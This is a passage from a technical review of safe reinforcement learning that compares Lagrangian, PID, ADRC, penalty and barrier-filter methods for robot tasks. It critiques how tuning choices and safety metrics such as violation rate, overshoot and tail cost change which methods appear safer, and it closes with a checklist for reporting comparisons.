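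Cheng, Yuan and their co-authors use an augmented Lagrangian, which makes the starting value of λ less important. Its quadratic penalty responds to predicted cost immediately, as in SAC-ALaM. With λ = 0, a penalty weight ρ of 1 and a predicted cost 3 above the limit, the effective multiplier on cost is 3 before λ is first updated. However, the designer has to choose ρ, and errors in the predicted cost directly affect the effective multiplier.

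### Fixed and automatic multipliers

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how return and cost depend on the multiplier. The 2025 version covers four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which a point-shaped robot drives in a circle, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers, using ten seeds and 10 million steps per run. They took the best multiplier to be the one at which the final cost crosses the limit of 25.

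The best multiplier differed between tasks, so a value tuned on one task can't be relied on for another. Larger multipliers reduced the return. Some of the variation may come from differences in reward scale, which Spoor and colleagues did not equalise. If a task's rewards were ten times as large, its multiplier would have to be ten times as large to give the same trade-off.

The standard automatic update matched the return of the best fixed multiplier on the circle and goal tasks and exceeded it on the other two, although training on the pushing task had not fully converged. The automatic multiplier starts at 0.001, so the learner first pursues reward almost without restriction and reduces its safety cost later, whereas the best fixed multiplier makes it more cautious from the start. The automatic version may therefore be the stronger baseline for final reward but the weaker one for violations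 during training.

The automatic method also needs much less compute. Testing 25 fixed values with ten seeds each takes 2.5 billion steps per task, compared with 100 million for ten automatic runs. A study that compares many methods is unlikely to run such a large search for one baseline.

Return also rose almost linearly with the permitted cost in these tasks, with no obvious point at which tightening the limit began to reduce return disproportionately. This fits the earlier prediction that a looser limit raises reward by itself.

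### Smoother updates

The standard update accumulates all past excess cost, so the multiplier keeps rising until cost has fallen back to the limit. By then it is often too high. The policy becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and cost climbs again. A PID update, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a common industrial controller, tries to reduce these swings:

λ = max( 0, K_P · e + K_I · (accumulated e) + K_D · (latest rise in J_C) )

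where e = J_C − d. The standard update is essentially the middle term alone, with K_I = α. The proportional term K_P · e follows the current cost, so a PID multiplier can fall even when the threshold is zero.

Spoor and colleagues compared the two updates using six seeds, with K_P and K_I both set to 0.0001 and K_D set to zero. The table gives the best return among policies that met the cost limit of 25. It also gives the share of training steps on which the average episode cost was above the limit, counting only steps after the learner first reached it.

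| Task | Standard update | PID update |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 / 44.7% | 47.82 / 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 / 47.3% | Never reached the limit |
| Button | 5.23 / 24.4% | 4.17 / 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 / 20.8% | 3.63 / 2.2% |

The PID multiplier was smoother, but the learner clearly performed better with it on only two tasks. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control needs careful tuning and can't serve as a drop-in replacement.

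The difference in gains may explain much of this result. The standard update's step size is 0.035, which is 350 times the PID update's integral gain. Suppose cost stays 25 above the limit, and both methods follow their published formulas and update the multiplier once every 20,000 steps. The standard multiplier then passes 5 after six updates, while the PID multiplier needs about 2,000 updates, or 40 million steps. A multiplier that grows this slowly could easily be smoother, and could also fail to bring cost down to the limit on the goal task. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the importance of gains than against the usefulness of PID control.

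A more elaborate update appears in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. ADRC stands for active disturbance rejection control. The method estimates how much the cost is changing for reasons other than the multiplier, such as noise or a shift in the policy, and corrects for this. It also replaces the fixed threshold with a target that starts at the current cost J₀ and approaches d gradually. If the cost is initially steady, the target is

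r(t) = d + ( J₀ − d ) · ( 1 + c·t ) · e^(−c·t)

where c sets the speed. With a starting cost of 65, a threshold of 25 and c = 0.1, the target is about 54 at t = 10 and 27 at t = 50. This avoids a sudden jump in the multiplier, but it deliberately tolerates excess cost early in training, which a filter is supposed to prevent.

Zhang and colleagues report that ADRC led to up to 74% fewer violations, 89% smaller violations and 67% lower average cost. The gains varied widely across the four learners and two tasks they tested (a car pushing a box and a racecar driving to goals). Compared with the standard update, ADRC reduced the violation rate by 50% for TD3 on the pushing task, but by only 4% for DDPG on the racecar task. Even with ADRC, violation rates during training ranged from 29% to 71%. These figures evidently measure how often an episode's cost exceeds its limit, not the share of unsafe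 steps.

They also varied the gains and found that every setting they tried did better than both PID and the standard update. They take this as evidence of robustness, but the violation rate depends heavily on the setting. For PPO on the racecar task, the rate is 70.0% with one of the gains set to 1, 33.1% at 0.1 and 20.4% at 0.01. PID has a rate of 79.3% and the standard update 84.4%, with one result for each. A similar search over the PID gains might have closed part of the gap.

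### Penalty weights

In the delivery robot example, a penalty that is too small leaves the short route as the best policy, while one that is too large can make standing still better than practising the detour. If early attempts at the detour still include m unsafe steps, each with a penalty of p, practising is the best option only when 8 − mp is greater than both 10 − 3p (the value of the short route) and 0 (the value of standing still).

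| Unsafe steps per early detour | Penalties that favour practising it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0.67 |
| 1 | Between 1 and 8 |
| 2 | Between 2 and 4 |
| 2.5 | None |

The less accurately the robot drives at first, the narrower the range of useful penalties. Starting with a low penalty and raising it later might help, because the robot can learn to drive accurately before violations are penalized heavily. A Lagrange multiplier that starts near zero follows this schedule, which is consistent with its good results on the two harder tasks in the study by Spoor and colleagues.

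Yun and colleagues' two penalty baselines on the lane task show the trade-off between safety and tracking accuracy. A penalty weight of 1 left almost every episode unsafe, while a weight of 1,000 doubled the tracking error. Intermediate weights might have given a better balance, so these two results don't show the best a penalty baseline can do.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, try to find the smallest sufficient penalty automatically. They consider tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state, and define safety as the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state. Their "Minmax penalty" is

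min( R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D / C )

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards per step. D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any policy that eventually finishes. C measures how much the agent's choice of policy affects its chance of ending safely, from 0 for no effect to 1 in a deterministic task. In one of their examples, each step costs 1, and the safe goal is two steps away but an unsafe state only one. With D = 2 and C = 1, the formula gives −2, and any harsher penalty makes the longer route better.

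D and C are hard to measure, so the practical algorithm estimates the penalty as the difference between the lowest and highest values that the learner has estimated so far. In a small gridworld with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared this learned penalty with fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well.

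They then added the learned penalty to TRPO and tested it on a Safety Gym task in which a point-shaped robot drives to goals. They modified the task so that hitting a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1, which makes plain TRPO a penalty baseline with a small weight. Plain TRPO had a high failure rate, and the learned penalty made it much lower, with some loss of return. Both versions use the same learner, so this is good evidence that the weight matters.

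The comparison with TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO is harder to interpret. In the main experiment both have a threshold of 0, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues call the best they found, and both still fail often. But ending the episode at the first collision also changes how fast the multiplier rises. If a collision costs 1, the average cost per episode is at most 1, so each update adds at most α, the step size, to the multiplier. In the original task, an average of 50 steps in hazards per episode would add 50α. A step size that suits the original task could therefore be far too small for the modified one. The baselines use Safety Gym's own implementations, and if they also kept the default step size, it may have been too small.

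An additional experiment on the modified task uses the usual threshold of 25. The cost per episode is at most 1, so J_C − d is always −24 or lower, the multiplier drops to zero, and TRPO-Lagrangian becomes plain TRPO. The result is not evidence against Lagrangian methods, because the constraint has no effect in this experiment.

A third experiment uses the original task, where episodes continue after a collision, again with a threshold of 25. The baselines can now exceed this limit, but the methods still have different goals. TRPO with the learned penalty is trained to avoid every hazard, while the baselines are allowed 25 steps per episode in one. TRPO with the learned penalty was safer but struggled to earn reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover this case, because it requires unsafe states to end the episode.

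### Tuning both sides

Comparisons that leave Lagrangian baselines at default settings can fairly be criticized, but barrier methods depend on tuning too, as the earlier results for η on Walker and the filter gain on the humanoid show. Cao and colleagues' barrier filter used one coefficient for four very different tasks, so it may have been as poorly tuned as any Lagrangian learner with default settings.

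Some of the effort behind a filter is also hard to count, and the number of training steps doesn't include it. The design rule for ISSA's safety index saves a search over k, but someone had to derive the rule and find the robot's limits. A published value such as k = 0.5 doesn't show how many others its designers tried.

If the filter comes with a good model, its designer can test margins and values of η in the model before the robot moves. Testing a Lagrangian method's starting multiplier or step size usually takes a full training run, with the violations that involves. When the aim is to protect a physical robot during training, violations in those tuning runs should count too, unless they happen in a simulator.

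An adequately tuned Lagrangian baseline would first need the same safety target as the filter. With a cost threshold of zero, the obvious choice, the multiplier can only rise. One alternative is to assign a cost of 1 when the robot comes within, say, 0.1 m of the forbidden zone, and to allow a small positive amount of this cost. The multiplier can then fall when the robot keeps its distance, and the robot can incur the allowed cost without entering the zone. The experimenter would still have to count actual entries, because the cost limit doesn't rule them out.

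The search over Lagrangian settings should cover several starting multipliers and step sizes spanning a few orders of magnitude, scaled to the size of the episode cost. The penalty baseline needs a similar range of weights. For a claim about training violations, the experimenter should select settings by training violations, because the settings with the best final return may start with almost no penalty. The filter's η, index parameters and margins should get as many trial runs as the baselines, and the final comparison should use new seeds. If the filter still has fewer violations than every Lagrangian setting, poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference.

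## How metrics and reporting change the ranking

Even after fair tuning, how the experimenter counts violations can change which of two learners looks safer. The studies covered so far use at least eight measures between them, and some of these rank the same runs in opposite orders.

### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What it records | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Final episode cost | Average total cost of an episode under the final policy | Everything that happened during training |
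| Violation rate | Share of steps that are unsafe | Whether a few episodes contain most of the unsafe steps |
| Share of episodes over budget | Episodes that cost more than the threshold | How far they exceed it |
| Total cost rate | Cost of the whole training run divided by its number of steps | Whether violations have stopped |
| Average overshoot | How far the average episode cost exceeds the budget, averaged over training | All cost within the budget |
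| Worst violation | Highest cost, or lowest h, on any step | How often violations happen |
| Intervention rate | Share of steps on which the filter changes the action | Whether the new action was safe |
| Slack rate | Share of steps on which the filter breaks its own condition | How much slack it used, and whether a violation followed |

The violation rate also depends on what the task does after a violation. If a collision ends the episode, a robot that always collides on its 100th step has a violation rate of 1%. Another robot, whose task continues after a violation, touches a hazard for 20 steps in each 1,000-step episode, so its rate is 2%. The first robot looks twice as safe, although it crashes in every episode.

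The worst recorded violation can only stay the same or increase as testing continues, so it is comparable only between methods tested for the same number of steps.

Intervention and slack rates describe the filter's activity, so they can't replace a count of violations. An intervention rate near zero may mean that the policy has learned to propose safe actions, as in Cheng and colleagues' pendulum task. But the rate was also low on Walker at η = 0.5, where the robot was speeding most of the time. Slack is just as ambiguous. With η = 0.5, if the delivery robot is 0.10 m from the forbidden zone, it must end the step at least 0.05 m away. If it ends at 0.04 m, the filter has used slack, but the robot is still outside the zone. If the model underestimates the robot's speed, the robot can enter the zone without the filter using any slack.

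### Two learners over 1,000 episodes

Learner A has 10 unsafe steps in each of its first 50 episodes and none in the other 950. Learner B averages 0.4 unsafe steps per episode throughout. A could be a Lagrangian method that eventually learns to avoid the danger, and B could be a filter with a small, permanent model error.

| Measure | Learner A | Learner B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final episode cost | 0 | 0.4 | A |
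| Unsafe steps during training | 500 | 400 | B |
| Average overshoot of a budget of 1 | 0.45 | 0 | B |

A exceeds the budget by 9 in 50 of the 1,000 episodes, which gives 450 / 1,000 = 0.45. B's average never exceeds it.

Whether B has fewer total unsafe steps than A depends on when the experiment stops. B reaches A's total of 500 after 1,250 episodes, and after 2,000 episodes B has 800 while A still has 500. For a physical robot that will train for exactly 1,000 episodes, B is the better choice if every unsafe step does the same damage. If the robot trains in a simulator, A is better because only the final policy can do harm.

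B can have an overshoot of zero even if some of its episodes exceed the budget. Its average of 0.4 unsafe steps per episode could come from 400 episodes with one unsafe step each, none of which exceeds a budget of 1. It could also come from 40 episodes with ten each, in which case 4% of episodes exceed the budget, almost as many as A's 5%. The share of episodes with any violation would be 40% in the first case and 4% in the second, so B could be much worse than A on this measure or slightly better.

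### Overshoot and pass marks in CRAX

The average overshoot comes from Tomilin and colleagues, who call it cumulative violation. It is the average over training of

max( J_C − d, 0 ) / d

where J_C is the average episode cost at that point in training. A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the budget by half the budget on average. Low cost late in training can't cancel an earlier excess, which is an advantage over a plain average of the cost. But the formula divides by d, so it has no value for a budget of zero, the one closest to a state-wise constraint.

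They report it for the standard Lagrangian method, its PID version, P3O and FOCOPS at the easiest of CRAX's three levels. On Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot must stay below a speed limit, all four finish well within the budget of 25, with final costs between 3 and 19. During training, however, every method except FOCOPS exceeds the budget, and P3O exceeds it by more than 25 on average. FOCOPS stays within budget mainly because it barely learns to walk. Its final reward is 228, compared with 2,443 for the standard Lagrangian method.

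P3O most often has the highest reward among CRAX's safe policies, but it also has the largest overshoot on almost every task where violations occur. The PID Lagrangian method overshoots less than the standard Lagrangian method on every task where either exceeds the budget. On two tasks no method ever exceeds the budget, but even plain PPO finishes within it there, so zero overshoot on those tasks is not evidence that any safety mechanism works.

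CRAX's main ranking has a different weakness. Several of the methods are designed to bring the cost to about 25, which is also the pass mark, so small differences in cost decide which methods pass. On the easiest navigation task, FOCOPS earns a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and fails, while the standard Lagrangian method earns 34.3 at a cost of 24.9 and wins. With ten seeds, the 95% confidence interval on this task extends about 5% of the mean to either side, or more than 1 unit of cost, so the experiment can't distinguish 24.9 from 25.1.

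Raising the pass mark to 25.5 would change the winner in 3 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. CRPO would go from 3 wins to 5 and be safe in 75% of the combinations instead of 58%, while FOCOPS would go from 6 wins to 5. P3O would keep its 8 wins, so its lead doesn't depend on the exact mark. The choice of tasks can also change the ranking, as with GUARD's two conflicting conclusions.

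A setting unrelated to safety can matter even more. PPO's clip parameter limits how much the policy may change in one update. Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the Lagrangian method's reward on the box-pushing task from 25.3 to 81.2, with the cost still close to 25. FOCOPS, which doesn't use this parameter, earned 50.3 with its base settings. The Lagrangian method therefore earned about half of FOCOPS's reward at 0.3 and about 60% more than FOCOPS at 0.1.

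### Two safety columns that disagree

The comparison of the Koopman barrier filter with Lagrangian and penalty baselines reports cost and violation rate. On the cart-pole tasks, where the cart must stay within 0.2 m of the centre, the two metrics lead to opposite conclusions. Each cell gives the final policy's return, cost and violation rate.

| Method | Stabilization | Tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman barrier filter | 88.6 / 9.6 / 0.0% | 97.0 / 23.9 / 0.0% |
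| SAC | 88.5 / 9.6 / 23.0% | 95.6 / 28.4 / 35.0% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 34.0 / 1.7 / 20.4% | 20.8 / 3.4 / 33.2% |
| SAC with penalty | 54.4 / 3.2 / 21.8% | 89.3 / 2.5 / 18.3% |

The filter is clearly the safest method on both tasks by violation rate, but not by cost. On stabilization, its cost is no lower than plain SAC's, and SAC-Lagrangian has the lowest cost. On tracking, the penalty baseline has about a tenth of the filter's cost and 92% of the filter's return.

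Kushwaha and Biron define the violation rate as the share of steps with h below zero, but they don't define the cost. One filter has a violation rate of zero and a cost of 9.6, so the two measures can't count the same events in the same episodes. Different episode lengths can't explain the mismatch, because a cost that counted unsafe steps would be zero at any length if there were none.

The results for the other robots don't resolve the problem. For the baselines on Walker and HalfCheetah, the cost is exactly 1,000 times the violation rate, as expected if each unsafe step costs 1 and an episode has 1,000 steps. The filter's results don't fit this pattern. Its cost of 66 on Walker would correspond to a violation rate of 6.6%, but the reported rate is 37.0%. Its cost of 191 on HalfCheetah would correspond to 19.1%, but the reported rate is 82.8%. The order on Walker also depends on the measure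 used. The filter is safer than the penalty baseline by cost (66 against 131) but less safe by violation rate (37.0% against 13.1%). SAC-Lagrangian is the safest by either measure.

On quadrotor tracking, by contrast, the filter's cost is high relative to its violation rate. Each learned baseline's cost is about 250 times its violation rate. At that ratio, the filter's cost of 32.3 would mean that 13% of its steps were unsafe, but the reported figure is 0.4%. So the cost column makes the filter look worse than the violation column does on the cart-pole and the quadrotor but better on the legged robots, and no single conversion factor would reconcile the two columns.

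The cart-pole barrier values also don't match the task description. The two barriers are 0.2 − p and p + 0.2, where p is the cart's position in metres. The smaller of the two can't exceed 0.2, its value at the centre. Kushwaha and Biron report minimum values of about 1.94 for stabilization and 1.81 for tracking, which are possible only with different units or a much wider limit. If the violation rate uses the same h as these values, a rate of zero doesn't show that the cart stayed within 0.2 m.

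They also describe 1.94 as the minimum across training, but write elsewhere that an episode's minimum barrier value rises above zero within the first 20,000 of 150,000 steps, so it must have been zero or negative at first. Whatever the units, the zero violation rate describes the final policy and doesn't rule out violations early in training.

Kushwaha and Biron do not explain what the cost counts, why its relation to the violation rate differs between the filter and the baselines, or which limit the barrier used. They say their code is available. Recomputing both columns from the cart's recorded positions, with the same limit for every method, would show whether the filter was safer. Until then, the cart-pole results are weak evidence that it was.

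### The reference behind a percentage

Studies often report a reduction relative to another method, and the size of the reduction depends heavily on which method that is. On quadrotor tracking, Kushwaha and Biron emphasise a 96.8% reduction relative to plain SAC. The reduction is about 73% relative to SAC-Lagrangian and 43% relative to the penalty baseline.

The filter avoids about 121 unsafe steps per 1,000 compared with SAC, 11 compared with SAC-Lagrangian and 3 compared with the penalty baseline. The comparison with SAC mostly shows that the task is dangerous for a learner that ignores safety. The 73% figure is the relevant one for comparing the two families, but it assumes that the violation rates are correct.

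Percentage reductions also become unstable when both rates are small. The filter's rate and the penalty baseline's rate each have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points over three seeds. If the filter's rate were 0.5% instead of 0.4%, its reduction relative to the penalty baseline would fall from 43% to 29%.

### Averages and tails

The same average cost can be spread over all episodes or concentrated in a few, as Policies A and B from the first section show. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) separates the two cases by averaging the cost of the worst 10% of episodes, a measure called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the paper's example, 90 of 100 episodes cost nothing and the other 10 cost 100 each. The mean is 10, well within a budget of 25, but the CVaR is 100.

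They evaluated five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, running each final policy for 100 episodes without exploration noise. The table shows the results for the simplest task, where a point-shaped robot drives to goals among hazards. The last column is derived from the two before it.

| Method | Return | Mean cost | Cost of worst 10% | Worst 10%'s share of all cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
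| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |

CPO has by far the lowest mean cost and is the only method with a mean within the budget of 25, but it ranks fourth by CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes. On each of the other two tasks, which tested two methods, the method with the lower mean cost also has the higher CVaR. These averages cover only one to four training runs per method, so the exact order may not be reliable, but no method came close to a CVaR of 25 on any of the three tasks.

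Tetteh and Fleming also report that the CVaR reached 10.2 times the mean on a pushing task. With non-negative costs, the ratio can't exceed 10, because the worst tenth of episodes can't account for more than the total cost. The figure presumably comes from dividing 204 by a mean rounded down to 20. It still shows that nearly all of the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

Stricter constraints didn't solve the problem on the navigation tasks. The methods tested were a multiplier that responds to the worst recent episodes, a network that predicts high costs for each state and action, a policy that observes its remaining budget, and a rule that puts safety first in states the learner judges to be dangerous. As the constraints became stricter, the return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130.

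Results were much better for legged robots with a speed limit. The paper's method, OQ-SAC, which penalizes the predicted worst costs with a fixed multiplier, kept the CVaR below 25 in every run on three of four robots. On the fourth, one run in five slightly exceeded that limit. Lagrangian learners also succeeded in single-run tests when they trained with a threshold well below the evaluation threshold.

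Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can often be safe and earn a high return in the same episode. On a navigation task with buttons, OQ-SAC did both in only 7% of episodes. But all the successes involve legged robots and all the failures involve navigation, so other differences between the tasks could explain the pattern. The study doesn't include a filter, so it can't show whether correcting the policy's actions would shorten the tail.

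The CVaR doesn't test state-wise safety either. Policy A's CVaR is 20, within the budget of 25, and Policy B's is 200, yet only B completes any episodes without a violation. If a single unsafe step can destroy the robot, B is the better policy, because unsafe steps after the first no longer matter. If the harm grows with every unsafe step, the two policies do equal harm on average and A is more predictable.

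Averaging over training runs causes the same problem as averaging over episodes. PPO-Lagrangian's mean CVaR on Hopper, a one-legged robot, is 18, which is within the budget. But at least one of its three runs exceeded 25, so training a single policy this way could easily have produced an unsafe one.

### What zero violations can prove

A policy that has no unsafe episodes in a test may still have some later. If each episode is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n safe episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

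p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Test episodes, all safe | Unsafe episodes could still be as common as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Kushwaha and Biron ran 30 final test episodes for each method. Even if all 30 were safe, the method's policies could still fail in almost one episode out of ten. Counting steps instead of episodes doesn't help, because consecutive steps are closely related, so ten episodes of 1,000 steps contain far less information than 10,000 independent trials. The 10,000 test episodes that Yun and colleagues ran are much stronger evidence. Ruling out a failure rate of one episode in a thousand takes about 3,000 safe episodes.

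Small tests also can't rank two methods that are both nearly safe. Suppose each method is tested for 30 episodes, and one has no unsafe episodes while the other has two. If the methods were equally safe and the two unsafe episodes were distributed at random among the 60, both would come from the same method about half the time.

Running more test episodes per policy gives little information about how safe a newly trained policy will be. The formula also applies to training runs. If none of three runs produces an unsafe policy, up to 63% of future runs could still produce one. The bound falls to 45% for five runs and 26% for ten. A small spread between runs can be due to chance. On two CRAX tasks, Tomilin and colleagues got a narrower confidence interval with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

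These bounds use only the test results. A filter with a valid barrier function and an accurate model also has a safety proof, so a short test with no violations is more convincing for it than for a Lagrangian learner. But the proof holds only if its assumptions are true, and ten episodes may never reach the states where the model is wrong.

### What a comparison should report

- One definition of an unsafe step, computed from the true state in the same way for every method, and whether a violation ends the episode.
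- The constraint and budget that each method was trained to meet.
- The number of unsafe steps from the first interaction onwards, plotted over training, with any warm-up data and tuning runs on the real system.
- For the final policy, the share of episodes without a violation, the mean cost, the cost of the worst 10% of episodes and the worst single violation.
- The return from the same episodes, since a robot that stands still is usually safe.
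- For filters, the intervention and slack rates, with the size of the corrections and of the slack.
- The number of test episodes and training runs, with a separate result for each run.
- Unnormalised results for every baseline, so that readers can calculate a reduction relative to whichever one they consider relevant.
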